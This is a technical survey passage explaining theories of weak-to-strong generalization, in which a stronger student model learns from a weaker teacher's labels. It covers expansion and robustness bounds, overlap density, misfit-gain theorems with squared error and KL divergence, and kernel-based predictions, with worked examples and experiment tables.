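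correction rate ≥ c × (1 − breakage rate)

A robust student thus can't keep the teacher's right answers without also correcting some of its wrong ones.

The remaining steps turn this into a limit on the error. Each correction adds to the disagreement and removes an error, while each breakage adds to both. With two possible answers, this gives:

student error = d + α(1 − 2 × correction rate)

With more than two answers, the right-hand side is an upper limit. The third condition limits the breakage rate to at most one quarter, so the correction rate is at least 3c/4. Substituting that value gives the theorem for a robust student. The next section calls the disagreement d misfit and treats it as a measure of the gain.

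The bound falls as the student's disagreement with the teacher falls, but it does not apply to a student that copies the teacher perfectly. Such a student would have d = 0, and the bound would put its error below α, although its error is exactly α. It does not meet the bound's conditions because it gives a mislabelled example and its correctly labelled neighbour different answers, so it is not robust at either of them. Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion condition fails if some possible student can match every weak label. The correctly labelled examples on which that student is robust have no mislabelled neighbours, so they do not expand.

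Making the student more flexible therefore has two opposite effects on the bound. A more flexible student can fit the weak labels better, which lowers d, but it can also separate the teacher's errors from their neighbours more easily, which may lower c. Lang and colleagues use this to explain why neither simple nor flexible students are consistently better in practice.

A large language model can probably fit almost any set of labels, including an exact copy of its teacher's, so the theorem can apply to it only if we restrict the possible students to those that training actually produces. The theorem then explains why a robust student drops its teacher's errors, but not why training produces a robust student instead of a copy. Burns and colleagues showed that training can produce a copy when the prompt includes the teacher's verdict. A student that repeats the verdict is not robust if we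 count two prompts that differ only in the verdict as neighbours.

### Applying the theorem to the film reviews

Lang and colleagues measured each quantity in the theorem except robustness, for the student with sentence embeddings. The simplified bound below is the one stated above, with full robustness assumed:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
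| Measured expansion, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Disagreement with weak labels, d | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Simplified bound | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Published bound | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Measured student error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the simplified bound is 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.272) = 0.09. This is below the teacher's error, so the theorem predicts a gain. For positive reviews, the bound is 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 0.7455) = 0.37. This is above the teacher's error, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain. The measured errors show the same split between negative and positive reviews.

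The published figures come from a tighter version of the theorem. Its bound for a fully robust student is (d − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

The disagreements and student errors reported are the worst values from five training runs. On positive reviews, the student's average error was 30.9%, slightly below the rule's 32.9%. So the student did not reliably beat the rule, but it did not usually do worse either.

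If we assume that the worst disagreement and the worst error came from the same run, we can estimate that the student corrected about 86% of the rule's errors on negative reviews and got wrong about 3% of the answers the rule got right. On positive reviews, the figures were about 41% and 23%. So even on positive reviews, where it made no net gain, the student did more than copy the rule, correcting many errors while introducing slightly more.

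The assumption of full robustness matters a good deal. If the student were not robust on 10% of the negative reviews, the simplified bound would rise from 0.090 to 0.118, just above the teacher's error. The tighter bound would rise only to about 0.07, still below the teacher's error. On positive reviews, the disagreement of 0.29 is barely within the limit of 0.2905 set by the simplified theorem's third condition, so almost any lack of robustness would make that theorem inapplicable.

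### Examples that the teacher leaves unlabelled

A second theorem covers coverage expansion. It assumes that the uncovered examples of a class expand both to the correctly labelled examples of that class and to the mislabelled ones. If the student is fully robust, and d is below c(1 − q − α), then its error on uncovered examples is at most the larger of q and

(d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

Lack of robustness on a share ρ of the uncovered examples adds ρ × (1 + α/(1 − 2α)).

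The argument again relies on the student answering neighbouring examples the same way. If the student gets an uncovered example wrong, it also gets the correctly labelled neighbours wrong and so disagrees with their labels. If it gets the example right, it also gets the mislabelled neighbours right and disagrees with their labels. Correctly labelled examples outnumber mislabelled ones, so mistakes on uncovered examples tend to cause more disagreement than right answers do. A student that rarely disagrees with the labels can therefore make few such mistakes.

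In the ideal case, where c is 1 and q is 0, the limit becomes (d − α)/(1 − 2α). If the teacher's error α is 20% and the student disagrees with 26% of the teacher's labels (d), the student's error is at most 0.06/0.6, or 10%. The same formula applies to labels flipped at random on two-choice questions, where a student with true error e disagrees with a share α + e(1 − 2α) of the labels.

Blum and Mitchell derived this limit in 1998 for co-training, a method in which two models learn from different parts of each example. They assumed that the two parts are statistically independent within each true class, so the student's part doesn't help predict which examples in a class the teacher mislabels. The teacher's errors are therefore random relative to the student's input, even if the teacher follows a fixed rule. Their result is the special case of the theorem with c = 1.

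For the film reviews, Lang and colleagues used a version of the theorem that allows different amounts of expansion to the two kinds of covered example:

| | Uncovered negative reviews | Uncovered positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to mislabelled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on student error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Measured student error, worst run | 0.16 | 0.29 |

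Both bounds are better than random guessing, although the student saw no uncovered reviews in training. However, the bound for negative reviews is sensitive to small changes in the disagreement. On the rounded figures, raising the disagreement from 0.12 to 0.13 would raise the bound from about 0.35 to 0.64.

### Students that are robust on average

Full robustness is hard to achieve, because a single unusual paraphrase that changes the student's answer violates it. Earlier theories based on expansion required it for most or all examples. In practice, students often outperform their teachers without special training for robustness.

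Lang and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. They call a student η-robust at an example if the probability that it answers a random neighbour differently from the example is at most η. If this probability averages 1% over all examples, the student is 0.1-robust on at least 90% of them. A student can meet this standard even if some paraphrases of every review change its answer.

In exchange, the data must satisfy a stronger form of expansion. Under the ordinary definition, a set can count as having many neighbours even if most are connected to it only through rare paraphrases. The student could answer differently on exactly those paraphrases and still be robust on average. Robust expansion prevents this by ignoring connections that carry little probability. Every group of neighbours that accounts for at least 1 − η of the total connection weight must be large enough. With these two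 changes, both theorems still hold.

### How strong the evidence for expansion is

A random sample of reviews rarely contains two paraphrases of the same review, so Lang and colleagues had to generate the neighbours. A paraphrasing model first rewrote a review to remove "incredible" or "horrible". GPT-4 then rewrote the result to include whichever of the two words the original lacked. In their example, "an incredible burden" becomes "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". The rule mislabels the original but labels the final version correctly. A classifier trained on correct labels screened out paraphrases that seemed to change the sentiment.

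The results depend on the choice of neighbourhood. A broader one would connect more examples and raise expansion, but a student would be less likely to give all the neighbours the same answer. The theory does not specify which neighbourhood to use, so it might predict a gain with one choice but not with another.

Expansion is also hard to check. The theorem depends on the worst-expanding set that any student could produce. Checking all subsets exactly is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known. Lang and colleagues leave open whether it is easier to check only the sets that students can produce. They prove that a finite sample can give a reliable estimate of expansion, but finding the worst set in the sample is still intractable.

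They instead trained five students on random subsets of the covered reviews and took the lowest expansion among them. Another student might have had lower expansion, so this method can overestimate the worst-case expansion. It can also underestimate it, because they generated only one neighbour for each review and may have missed others.

The possible overestimate matters less for the five students they measured, since the proof uses only the expansion of the student whose error it limits. But for a single student, the estimate is close to a measurement of the outcome. Robustness aside, it divides two shares:

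- the share of mislabelled reviews whose correctly labelled paraphrase the student gets right
- the share of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right.

If the student treats paraphrases alike, this ratio is the correction rate divided by one minus the breakage rate. The rough rates above give 0.89 for negative reviews and 0.53 for positive ones, close to the measured expansions of 0.848 and 0.497. Calculating the ratio also requires a trained student and the true labels, so the experiment shows that the theory is consistent with the results, but not that anyone could have predicted them.

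Evidence from other tasks is limited. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies the correction theorem to a model that outlines densely packed cell nuclei in brain images. The model's output contained fewer errors than the automatic labels it trained on. Its measured error was 0.17, well below the calculated limit of 0.32.

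Lang and colleagues suggest using the theory to design training methods that fit the weak labels while keeping the student as robust as possible. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies the idea of neighbourhood robustness to models that grade individual steps of biological reasoning. Its theoretical analysis finds that enforcing robustness need not increase the complexity term in a standard bound on the student's error.

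### Examples with both an easy and a hard pattern

The theorems do not specify which kinds of data have high expansion. In the film reviews, the teacher uses only the word "incredible", but many reviews with that word also contain other signs of praise. The student could learn about sentiment from those signs and apply what it learns to reviews without the word.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, base a general explanation on such coincidences. They distinguish easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. An example may contain either kind, both or neither, and overlap density is the share that contain both.

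When an example contains both the easy and the hard pattern, the teacher can label it fairly accurately from the easy one. The student can learn the hard pattern from these labels and then answer examples that contain only the hard pattern, on which the teacher does little better than guessing.

Suppose that, of 1,000 examples, 400 contain only an easy pattern, 400 contain both the easy pattern and a hard one, and 200 contain only the hard one. A teacher that correctly labels 90% of the 800 examples with the easy pattern and half of the other 200 has an accuracy of 82%. If the student is as accurate as the teacher on the 800 and learns the hard pattern well enough to get 90% of the other 200 right, its accuracy is 90%.

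The student corrects errors on examples where the teacher lacked the relevant pattern. It tends to keep errors on examples with only the easy pattern, because it has no better evidence there than the teacher had.

Shin and colleagues support the explanation with a version of Lang and colleagues' theorem. They assume expansion from the correctly labelled examples with both patterns to the mislabelled examples with only the hard one, and then bound the student's error on examples with only the hard pattern. The bound depends on how well the two groups connect, not on overlap density, or how many examples contain both patterns. That number still matters because the student needs enough of these examples to learn the hard pattern from a finite dataset.

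A simulation directly controlled which patterns each example contained. It started with 100 examples containing only the easy pattern and 100 containing only the hard pattern, then added examples containing both, five at a time. Most of the student's gain came on examples with only the hard pattern. On examples with only the easy pattern, the student did worse than its teacher at first, because wrong labels elsewhere in the training data interfered, but it gradually caught up. On examples with both patterns, it also did worse at first but eventually overtook the teacher.

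Real datasets do not come with these patterns marked, so Shin and colleagues estimate them in two steps:

1. They take examples on which the teacher has low confidence to contain only the hard pattern.
2. Among the remaining examples, they take those whose representations most resemble the first group to contain both patterns.

They tested this on 19 language datasets, using the same teacher and student models as EleutherAI. They trained linear probes on the models' features and varied the share of apparent overlap examples from 0% to 100%. They also ran the test on nine datasets where the teacher combined several hand-written rules and the student was a small neural network.

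Student accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap examples, but the size of the gain varied between datasets. With few overlap examples or unreliable detection, the student could do worse than its teacher. In intermediate cases, it did about as well as the teacher or slightly better. With many overlap examples and reliable detection, it approached the strong ceiling.

These experiments don't completely isolate the effect of overlap. The examples without apparent overlap include those the teacher is least confident about, which it probably labels less accurately. Replacing them with overlap examples may therefore help partly by removing wrong labels. Raising the share of overlap examples can also shrink the training set when the dataset contains few of them. The simulation avoids having to detect overlap, but its data have the two-pattern structure by design.

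Shin and colleagues also used overlap to choose between sources of training data. Their algorithm samples each source, estimates its overlap density and then draws more often from sources with higher estimates, while still trying the others occasionally. In a simulation with five sources, one with an overlap density of 0.8 and the rest at 0.2 or below, the algorithm chose the best source more often over time and produced a better student than random sampling did. On real datasets it sometimes helped, but Shin and colleagues do not expect it to help where overlap is rare or hard to detect. The section on filtering also covers selection by overlap.

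The detection method depends on the teacher having low confidence when it lacks the relevant pattern. A teacher that relies on a misleading cue may instead be confident and wrong. The rule for film reviews, for example, has no confidence score and gives "an incredible burden" the same label as real praise. If a model makes the same kind of mistake with high confidence, the first step will not flag the example, and the second may select it as reliably labelled.

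## Why the gain can equal the student's misfit

A student's features may not let it reproduce its teacher's predictions, however long it trains. Misfit is the distance between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proved that, under certain conditions, the student improves on its teacher by at least this distance. The proof depends on which functions the student can learn, whereas the theory of expansion compares neighbouring examples.

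### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers regression, where models predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Charikar and colleagues measure the distance between two functions by the average squared difference between their predictions. Three such distances matter:

- **Teacher error** is the distance from the teacher to the truth.
- **Student error** is the distance from the student to the truth.
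- **Misfit** is the distance from the student to the teacher.

The student keeps the representation it acquired in pretraining, and fine-tuning adjusts only a final layer on top of it. Call a function reachable if some setting of that layer produces it. The theorem has three conditions:

- The truth is reachable.
- The reachable functions form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two reachable functions is also reachable. Linear final layers meet this condition, because an average of linear functions is linear.
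- Training finds the reachable function closest to the teacher over all inputs, not just over a sample.

Then:

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

The theorem places no condition on the teacher, which can be any function at all.

### A two-dimensional example

We can picture a function as a point, with one coordinate for each independent way it can vary. In an example with two coordinates, the truth is at (0, 0) and the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis. The teacher is at (1, 2), so its squared distance from the truth is 1² + 2² = 5.

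Training takes the student to (1, 0), the point on the axis closest to the teacher. The student's error there is 1 and its misfit is 4, which equals the gain. The student has copied all of the horizontal part of the teacher's error but none of the vertical part, because no reachable function contains the vertical part.

A teacher at (2, 1) also has an error of 5, but its student ends up at (2, 0) with an error of 4. The misfit and the gain are both only 1, because the student can represent more of this teacher's error.

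If the teacher is on the axis, say at (1, 0), the student can match it exactly, so the misfit and the gain are both 0. This is close to what happened with Burns and colleagues' linear probes, where the student had all of the teacher's features and gained little.

A student with a large misfit can still be inaccurate, because misfit measures only how much of the teacher's error the student dropped. A teacher at (3, 10) has an error of 109 and a misfit of 100, so its student has an error of 9, far higher than the error of the student whose teacher is at (1, 2).

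### The proof

Write F for the truth, T for the teacher and S for the student. Let ⟨u, v⟩ stand for the average of u(x) × v(x) over all inputs. Expanding the square in the teacher's error gives:

teacher error = student error + misfit + 2⟨F − S, S − T⟩

The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. To check this, move the student a small fraction t of the way from S towards F. Both of these points are reachable, so by convexity the new point is too. Its distance from the teacher is:

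misfit + 2t⟨F − S, S − T⟩ + t² × student error

S is the closest reachable point to the teacher, so this distance cannot be smaller than the misfit. Subtracting the misfit and dividing by t leaves 2⟨F − S, S − T⟩ + t × student error ≥ 0. As t shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes, so the first term cannot be negative.

Geometrically, the student S is the projection of the teacher onto the convex set, and the angle at S between the teacher and the truth F is at least 90 degrees. With a linear final layer, the student could also move directly away from F and stay in the set. The same argument applies in the opposite direction, so the last term is 0 and the gain equals the misfit.

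The gain can be larger than the misfit if the set of points the student can reach has an edge. Suppose the student in the example can reach only the part of the axis between −0.5 and 0.5. It then ends up at (0.5, 0) with an error of 0.25, so the misfit is 4.25 and the gain is 4.75.

When performance is measured by counting right and wrong answers, the gain need not equal the misfit, because a student can also differ from its teacher by getting wrong what the teacher got right. In the regression theorem, the first two conditions ensure that where the student differs from its teacher, it moves, on balance, towards the truth.

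### How closely gain and misfit match in experiments

Charikar and colleagues first used artificial data, with a random five-layer network as the true representation. They pretrained a two-layer teacher and an eight-layer student on ten tasks, then trained linear final layers for 100 new tasks, with 2,000 examples at each stage. The gain almost exactly equalled the misfit.

For linear layers, the theorem predicts an exact match under ideal conditions, so this result mainly shows that finite data and imperfect representations had little effect on that match. The researchers also tested a case the theorem doesn't cover, putting a nonlinear function after the final layer, which makes the reachable set non-convex. The gain still followed the misfit for all three functions they tried.

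Gain also rose with misfit when models predicted properties of real molecules. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained for 100 epochs (passes through its training data). The teachers had two layers, between 8 and 96 hidden units, and only two epochs of pretraining. The relationship largely held when models graded school essays and French reviews of public services.

These results suggested a way to choose among several teachers. A researcher can train a student on each teacher's labels, subtract each student's misfit from its teacher's error, and keep the student with the smallest difference. By the theorem, this difference is an upper limit on the student's error. Measuring misfit requires no true labels, but measuring the teacher's error does, and anyone who has those labels could usually use them to test the students directly.

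The table compares this rule with choosing the student of the largest teacher. The errors are averages over three data splits. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows how well the rule ranked all eight students.

| Dataset | Error of the rule's choice | Error with the largest teacher | Lowest error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
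| ESOL | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| FreeSolv | 5.00 | 4.78 | 3.84 | 0.57 |

The rule found the best student on two datasets and the fourth best on FreeSolv. Choosing the largest teacher did as well on those two datasets and slightly better on FreeSolv, though results there varied a lot between splits. So these experiments don't show that misfit helps to choose a teacher.

They also show that the theorem's conditions did not hold. On Lipop, all eight students had errors 0.04 to 0.17 above the supposed limit. On ESOL, the limit was negative for four of the eight, and a squared error cannot be negative.

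### When misfit overstates the gain

One possible reason is that the truth was out of reach. In the two-dimensional example, keep the teacher at (1, 2) and the student at (1, 0), but move the truth up from the axis:

| Truth | Teacher error | Student error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 5 | −4 | 4 |

The misfit is the same in every row because it does not depend on the true labels. Without those labels, nobody could tell the three cases apart. In the last row, the student has dropped something the teacher got right.

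Charikar and colleagues produced this last case by swapping the roles of their networks. The teacher then had the better representation, and the student's loss of accuracy was about equal to its misfit. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each, because the eight-layer student then learned a worse representation than its two-layer teacher.

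A second version of their theorem allows for an unreachable truth. If ε is the squared distance from the truth to the nearest reachable function, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order √ε. For a linear final layer, the geometry gives an explicit limit:

gain ≥ misfit − 2√(misfit × ε)

With a misfit of 0.25, an ε of only 0.01 reduces the guaranteed gain from 0.25 to 0.15. The guaranteed gain falls to zero when ε reaches 0.0625.

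Gain and misfit can also differ because the data is finite. Suppose sampling noise is equally likely to move the student in the original example half a unit to the left or right of (1, 0). Its misfit rises from 4 to 4.25 in both cases, but its average gain falls from 4 to 3.75. The second version of the theorem allows for this difference by adding terms that shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes 16 times as much data.

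In principle, finite data could also produce a gain where the original theorem predicts none. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines a student that fits the same class of linear functions as its teacher and trains to convergence with no penalty on large weights. With unlimited data, this student would copy its teacher, so any gain must come from the limited sample.

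Misfit is least informative about the gain when training stops early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses students that would copy their teachers exactly if they trained for long enough. An untrained student predicts zero everywhere and has an error of 1. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student starts with a misfit of 0.9 and a gain of −0.9. After unlimited training, misfit and gain are both 0. In between, the student can be much more accurate than its teacher. At best, its error can fall to the order of the teacher's error squared, here about 0.01. Misfit therefore falls throughout training, while the gain rises from −0.9 to above zero and then returns to zero. The section on early stopping explains why.

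### From squared error to classification

Language models usually output probabilities, and standard fine-tuning does not minimise squared error. It minimises cross-entropy, which is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the same answers:

KL(p‖q) = sum over answers of p × log(p / q)

The divergence is zero when p and q are equal, but its value depends on their order. This gives two ways to train a student:

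- **Forward KL** is KL(teacher‖student). It differs from the usual cross-entropy only by a term that the student cannot change, so minimising either one leads to the same student. It penalises a student heavily for giving little probability to an answer that the teacher considers likely.
- **Reverse KL** is KL(student‖teacher). It penalises a student heavily for giving probability to an answer that the teacher considers very unlikely.

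A student that can match every label will do so under both forward and reverse KL, so the choice between them matters only when it can't. Suppose two questions look identical to the student, and the teacher puts the chance of "correct" at 99% for one and 50% for the other. The student has to give both the same prediction. Forward KL is lowest when that prediction is the plain average, 74.5%. Reverse KL is lowest when the student averages the log-odds instead, which gives about 91%. Reverse KL therefore gives more weight to the confident label, which helps only if that label is right.

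Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the projection proof to Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared error and KL divergence. For classification, their result is:

cross-entropy(truth, student) ≤ cross-entropy(truth, teacher) − KL(student‖teacher)

The student must train on reverse KL, because the projection argument works only when the student's output comes first in the divergence. The student must still be able to represent the true function, and the set of functions it can represent must still be convex.

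An ordinary classifier violates the convexity condition. Its final layer passes a linear score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns scores into probabilities. Averaging two S-curves that rise in different places can give a curve with two steps, which no single sigmoid produces. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student use a weighted average of k final layers. This removes the convexity condition but adds an error term of order 1/√k, provided the layers' probabilities do not come too close to 0 or 1. With c classes, the term grows to order √(c/k).

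They tested this with k = 100 on four language datasets, using GPT-2 as the teacher and its three larger versions as students. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher. Larger students had both higher misfit and lower loss, but misfit consistently exceeded gain. A major reason was that the students could not match the truth, since even those trained on correct labels kept a substantial loss. When the researchers used the predictions of those students in place of the truth, gain and misfit matched more closely.

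The theorem does not explain why misfit rises with model size. If a larger model could represent every function that a smaller one could, its misfit would be equal or lower. The rise suggests that the larger GPT-2 models have different features, not just more of them, although imperfect optimisation may also contribute. The theorem also guarantees only a lower loss, not higher accuracy.

### Whether reverse KL helps in practice

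Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved a similar result for reverse KL. They also proved a version for finite data and a student that cannot represent the truth exactly, which keeps the convexity condition and adds error terms to the bound. They trained GPT-2 models to predict which chatbot response people prefer, using one dataset about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 combinations of teacher, student and dataset. But in two of the 12, students trained with the reverse losses still did worse than their teachers.

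Standard training has weaker guarantees. In a companion paper, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed an extra assumption to prove a misfit theorem for forward KL. Without convexity or a reachable truth, they proved only that the two models' errors differ by at most a constant times √misfit. This bound limits how much better or worse the student can be than its teacher, but does not guarantee that it improves. In *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended the bound to a wider family of training losses.

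The limit implies that a student cannot improve much while imitating its teacher almost perfectly. In the companion paper's experiments, training for more epochs made students imitate their teachers more closely and lowered the students' accuracy. The largest GPT-2 model fell below the 90.95% accuracy of its teacher, the smallest GPT-2 model.

Later results on reverse losses are more mixed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared forward and reverse cross-entropy on helpfulness and harmlessness data, using GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. The reverse loss gave higher accuracy on helpfulness for all six teacher–student pairs, by 0.7 points on average, but lower accuracy on harmlessness for five of the six, with an average drop of 0.3 points across all six.

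Reverse cross-entropy equals reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's answer, which measures how uncertain that answer is. A student therefore minimises it by putting as much probability as it can on the teacher's preferred answer, however slight the teacher's preference. This makes the loss useful when the teacher is usually right but unsure. When Xu and colleagues moved the teacher's probabilities close to 50% without changing its preferred answers, students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while those trained with the standard loss quickly got worse.

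This may explain the difference between the datasets. Students scored only 66–71% on helpfulness but 93–97% on harmlessness, so teachers were probably less sure of their helpfulness labels. A combined loss, which used reverse cross-entropy for the least confident labels and forward cross-entropy for the rest, beat the standard loss for all 12 pairs, by 0.03 to 3.2 points.

No choice of loss solves the problem of a teacher's confident errors. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify them, since it gives confident labels more weight.

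### Averaging over teachers instead of projecting

Xu and colleagues also proved a misfit theorem that requires neither a convex set nor a reachable truth. They average over many training runs instead of following one teacher and one student. Each run produces a different teacher, for instance by using a different sample of labelled data, and that teacher then trains a student.

For any given student, consider all the teachers that could have produced it, and average their predictions, weighted by how likely each teacher is. Xu and colleagues call this average the posterior mean teacher. Let r be the average squared distance between students and their posterior mean teachers. For squared error, with every quantity averaged over runs:

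student error ≤ teacher error − misfit + 2√(student error × r)

The proof starts from the same expansion as before. Averaging over the teachers that lead to the same student replaces T in the last term with the posterior mean teacher. A standard inequality then bounds that term. If students match their posterior mean teachers, r is 0 and the gain equals the misfit.

Suppose the true answer to a question is 3, and three equally likely teachers answer 2, 4 and 6. Their average squared error is 11/3. Suppose also that training on any of them produces the same student, which answers 4. The student's squared error is 1, so the gain is 8/3. The misfit, the average squared difference between the student's answer and the teachers', is also 8/3. The student has removed the variation between the teachers but kept the error in their average. If it answered 5 instead, the misfit would rise to 11/3, but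 the student's squared error would be 4, slightly worse than the teachers' average.

The theorem thus replaces conditions on the student's functions with a condition on training, that the student ends up near the average of its possible teachers. Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen in one case, when a very large student with random features learns from a linear teacher. If B measures the variation between teachers and the ratio of examples to input dimensions is γ < 1, then r goes to 0 and both misfit and gain approach B(1 − γ).

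This example is rather artificial because, as the number of dimensions grows, the part of the prediction that all teachers share shrinks to zero and only the variation between them remains. The student has a lower error than the teacher because it learns only a fraction γ of this variation. A model that always predicted zero would have a lower error than both. The example therefore shows that a student can discard variation between teachers, but not that it learns the task from them.

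The posterior mean teacher is usually impossible to compute, so Xu and colleagues approximated it by combining the predictions of several teachers trained on separate data. Students trained on the combined labels had lower test losses than students trained on a single teacher's labels, mainly because their predictions varied less between runs. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, however, this variation was only a small part of the students' loss. Most of it came from bias, the error that remains after averaging over runs, and larger students mainly reduced the bias.

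## How differences between the two models' features remove errors

Researchers can measure a student's misfit only after training the student. Two groups have tried to predict which errors a student will drop, using the features each model learned in pretraining. One group studied errors a teacher makes because it lacks useful features, while the other studied errors caused by noise in the teacher's own training labels. Their conclusions about whether the two models should have similar features seem to conflict.

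### What a linear model can express

Both groups treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear model on fixed features, so the model can output only weighted sums of those features. If no weighted sum separates sarcastic reviews from sincere ones, fine-tuning cannot teach the model to tell them apart.

The model also learns some patterns more easily than others. Its representations usually vary a lot in a few directions, known as principal directions, and very little in the rest. To follow a pattern along a direction with little variance, the model needs large weights, which training often penalises. If the representations have variance λ along a direction and the penalty has strength β, the trained model reproduces a fraction λ/(λ + β) of any pattern in that direction. When β is 0.1, this fraction is 91% if λ is 1 but only 9% if λ is 0.01.

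Because two models may have different numbers of features with different meanings, we compare their kernels rather than their individual features. A kernel is a table with a row and a column for every example, and each entry measures how similarly the model represents two examples. Any two models that process the same 1,000 examples have 1,000-by-1,000 kernels, and each kernel determines which patterns of answers its model can express across those examples.

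### Which errors pass to the student

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used kernels to calculate how far the student falls short of the strong ceiling. Let y be the list of true labels. Write P_w for the operation that keeps only the part of a pattern that the teacher's principal directions can express, with each direction scaled down as above. P_s does the same for the student. Then, with enough data:

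shortfall ≈ average squared entry of P_s(y − P_w y)

The shortfall is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the ceiling model. If the ceiling model is nearly perfect, the shortfall is also the student's error. P_w y is the part of the true labels y that the teacher can learn, so y − P_w y is the teacher's error. Applying P_s to this error keeps the part that the student's principal directions can express, which the student copies, and removes the rest.

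The theorem requires the training examples to represent the principal directions accurately. The remaining directions must have little effect on new examples. They may be very weak, or so numerous and evenly spread that they make all examples about equally different from one another.

Xue and colleagues illustrate the result with a task in which the true answer y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has a feature equal to y. The teacher has only a noisy version of it, √η × y + √(1 − η) × ζ, where ζ is independent noise with variance 1 and η is the share of signal. If η is 0.6, the best the teacher can do is predict 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error then has two parts:

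- It understates the true answer by 0.4y, which contributes 0.4² = 0.16 to its squared error.
- It adds 0.49ζ, which contributes 0.24.

The student can express the first part, because that part is a multiple of y, but it has no feature that tracks ζ. It therefore learns to predict 0.6y, and its error is 0.16, compared with the teacher's 0.40. The difference of 0.24 equals the misfit on new examples, as the misfit theorem predicts. The student fits its *training* labels almost perfectly, but the section on fitting wrong labels explains why that need not cancel the gain.

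The error that the student copies would matter less in classification. If the task were only to predict the sign of y, the teacher would be wrong about 22% of the time, while a student that predicts 0.6y would almost always be right.

Suppose the student had ζ as a second feature. It could still represent the true answer exactly, but it could also represent all of the teacher's error, so its error would rise from 0.16 to 0.40. An extra feature can therefore make a student worse if it is useless for the task but predicts the teacher's mistakes.

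### Predicting the student's error without labels

The formula for the shortfall contains the true labels, which nobody has in the situation that weak-to-strong experiments are meant to represent. Xue and colleagues therefore calculate the largest value that the expression can take for any pattern of labels of a given size. This worst case depends only on the two kernels. It gives an upper limit on the shortfall, and the researchers tested whether it also predicts the student's error on real tasks. In each of three setups they kept one student and varied the teacher:

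| Tasks | Student | Teachers | What fine-tuning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Final layer |
| Two text classification tasks | NV-Embed-v2, a text embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Final layer |
| Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

Across these 200 teacher–student pairs, the measure rose with the student's error in every setup. The third setup is furthest from the theory, because fine-tuning changed the features too. Even with the least favourable settings of the measure, the rank correlation there was around 0.6.

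The measure also reflected differences that model size did not. Some molecular teachers with a hidden size of 64 produced better students than some teachers twice as wide, probably because the smaller teachers had been pretrained for longer. Among the smaller language models, size predicted the student's error poorly, but the kernel measure still tracked it.

However, the prediction depended partly on labels. The measure has settings for how many directions count as principal and how strongly to scale them down. For the language models in the third setup, the researchers tried 98 combinations and reported the best one for each dataset, which they could identify only because they knew the students' errors. The molecular results depend less on this kind of selection, because the researchers used the same settings for all three properties.

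A good score also does not mean a large gain. In the example with the noisy feature, raising η from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the teacher's error from 0.40 to 0.10 and the student's from 0.16 to 0.01. The measure improves, but the gain shrinks from 0.24 to 0.09. The square of the measure equals the teacher's error in this example, so the measure may work partly because it reflects the teacher's accuracy. Anyone who trained a teacher on correct labels could hold some back to test its accuracy directly, so that accuracy would be a harder benchmark for the measure to beat than model size.

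Xue and colleagues also derived a variant that applies P_s a second time. In the example, the square of this variant is 0.16, which equals the student's error. On real models, the two versions performed about equally well.

### Errors from noisy training labels

Even a teacher with all the features it needs can make mistakes, because it learned from a limited number of labels, some of them wrong. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how much of this error reaches the student.

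The analysis starts from the finding that fine-tuning needs few adjustable directions. A model's intrinsic dimension on a task is the smallest number of directions it needs to perform the task nearly as well as possible. ELECTRA, a language model with 110 million parameters, needed only 700 adjustable numbers to keep 90% of its full accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews. Four smaller BERT models needed between 4,000 and 8,500. Earlier work had also found that stronger pretrained models need fewer dimensions.

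The theory uses five quantities:

- d_w and d_s are the numbers of dimensions in the teacher's and the student's features.
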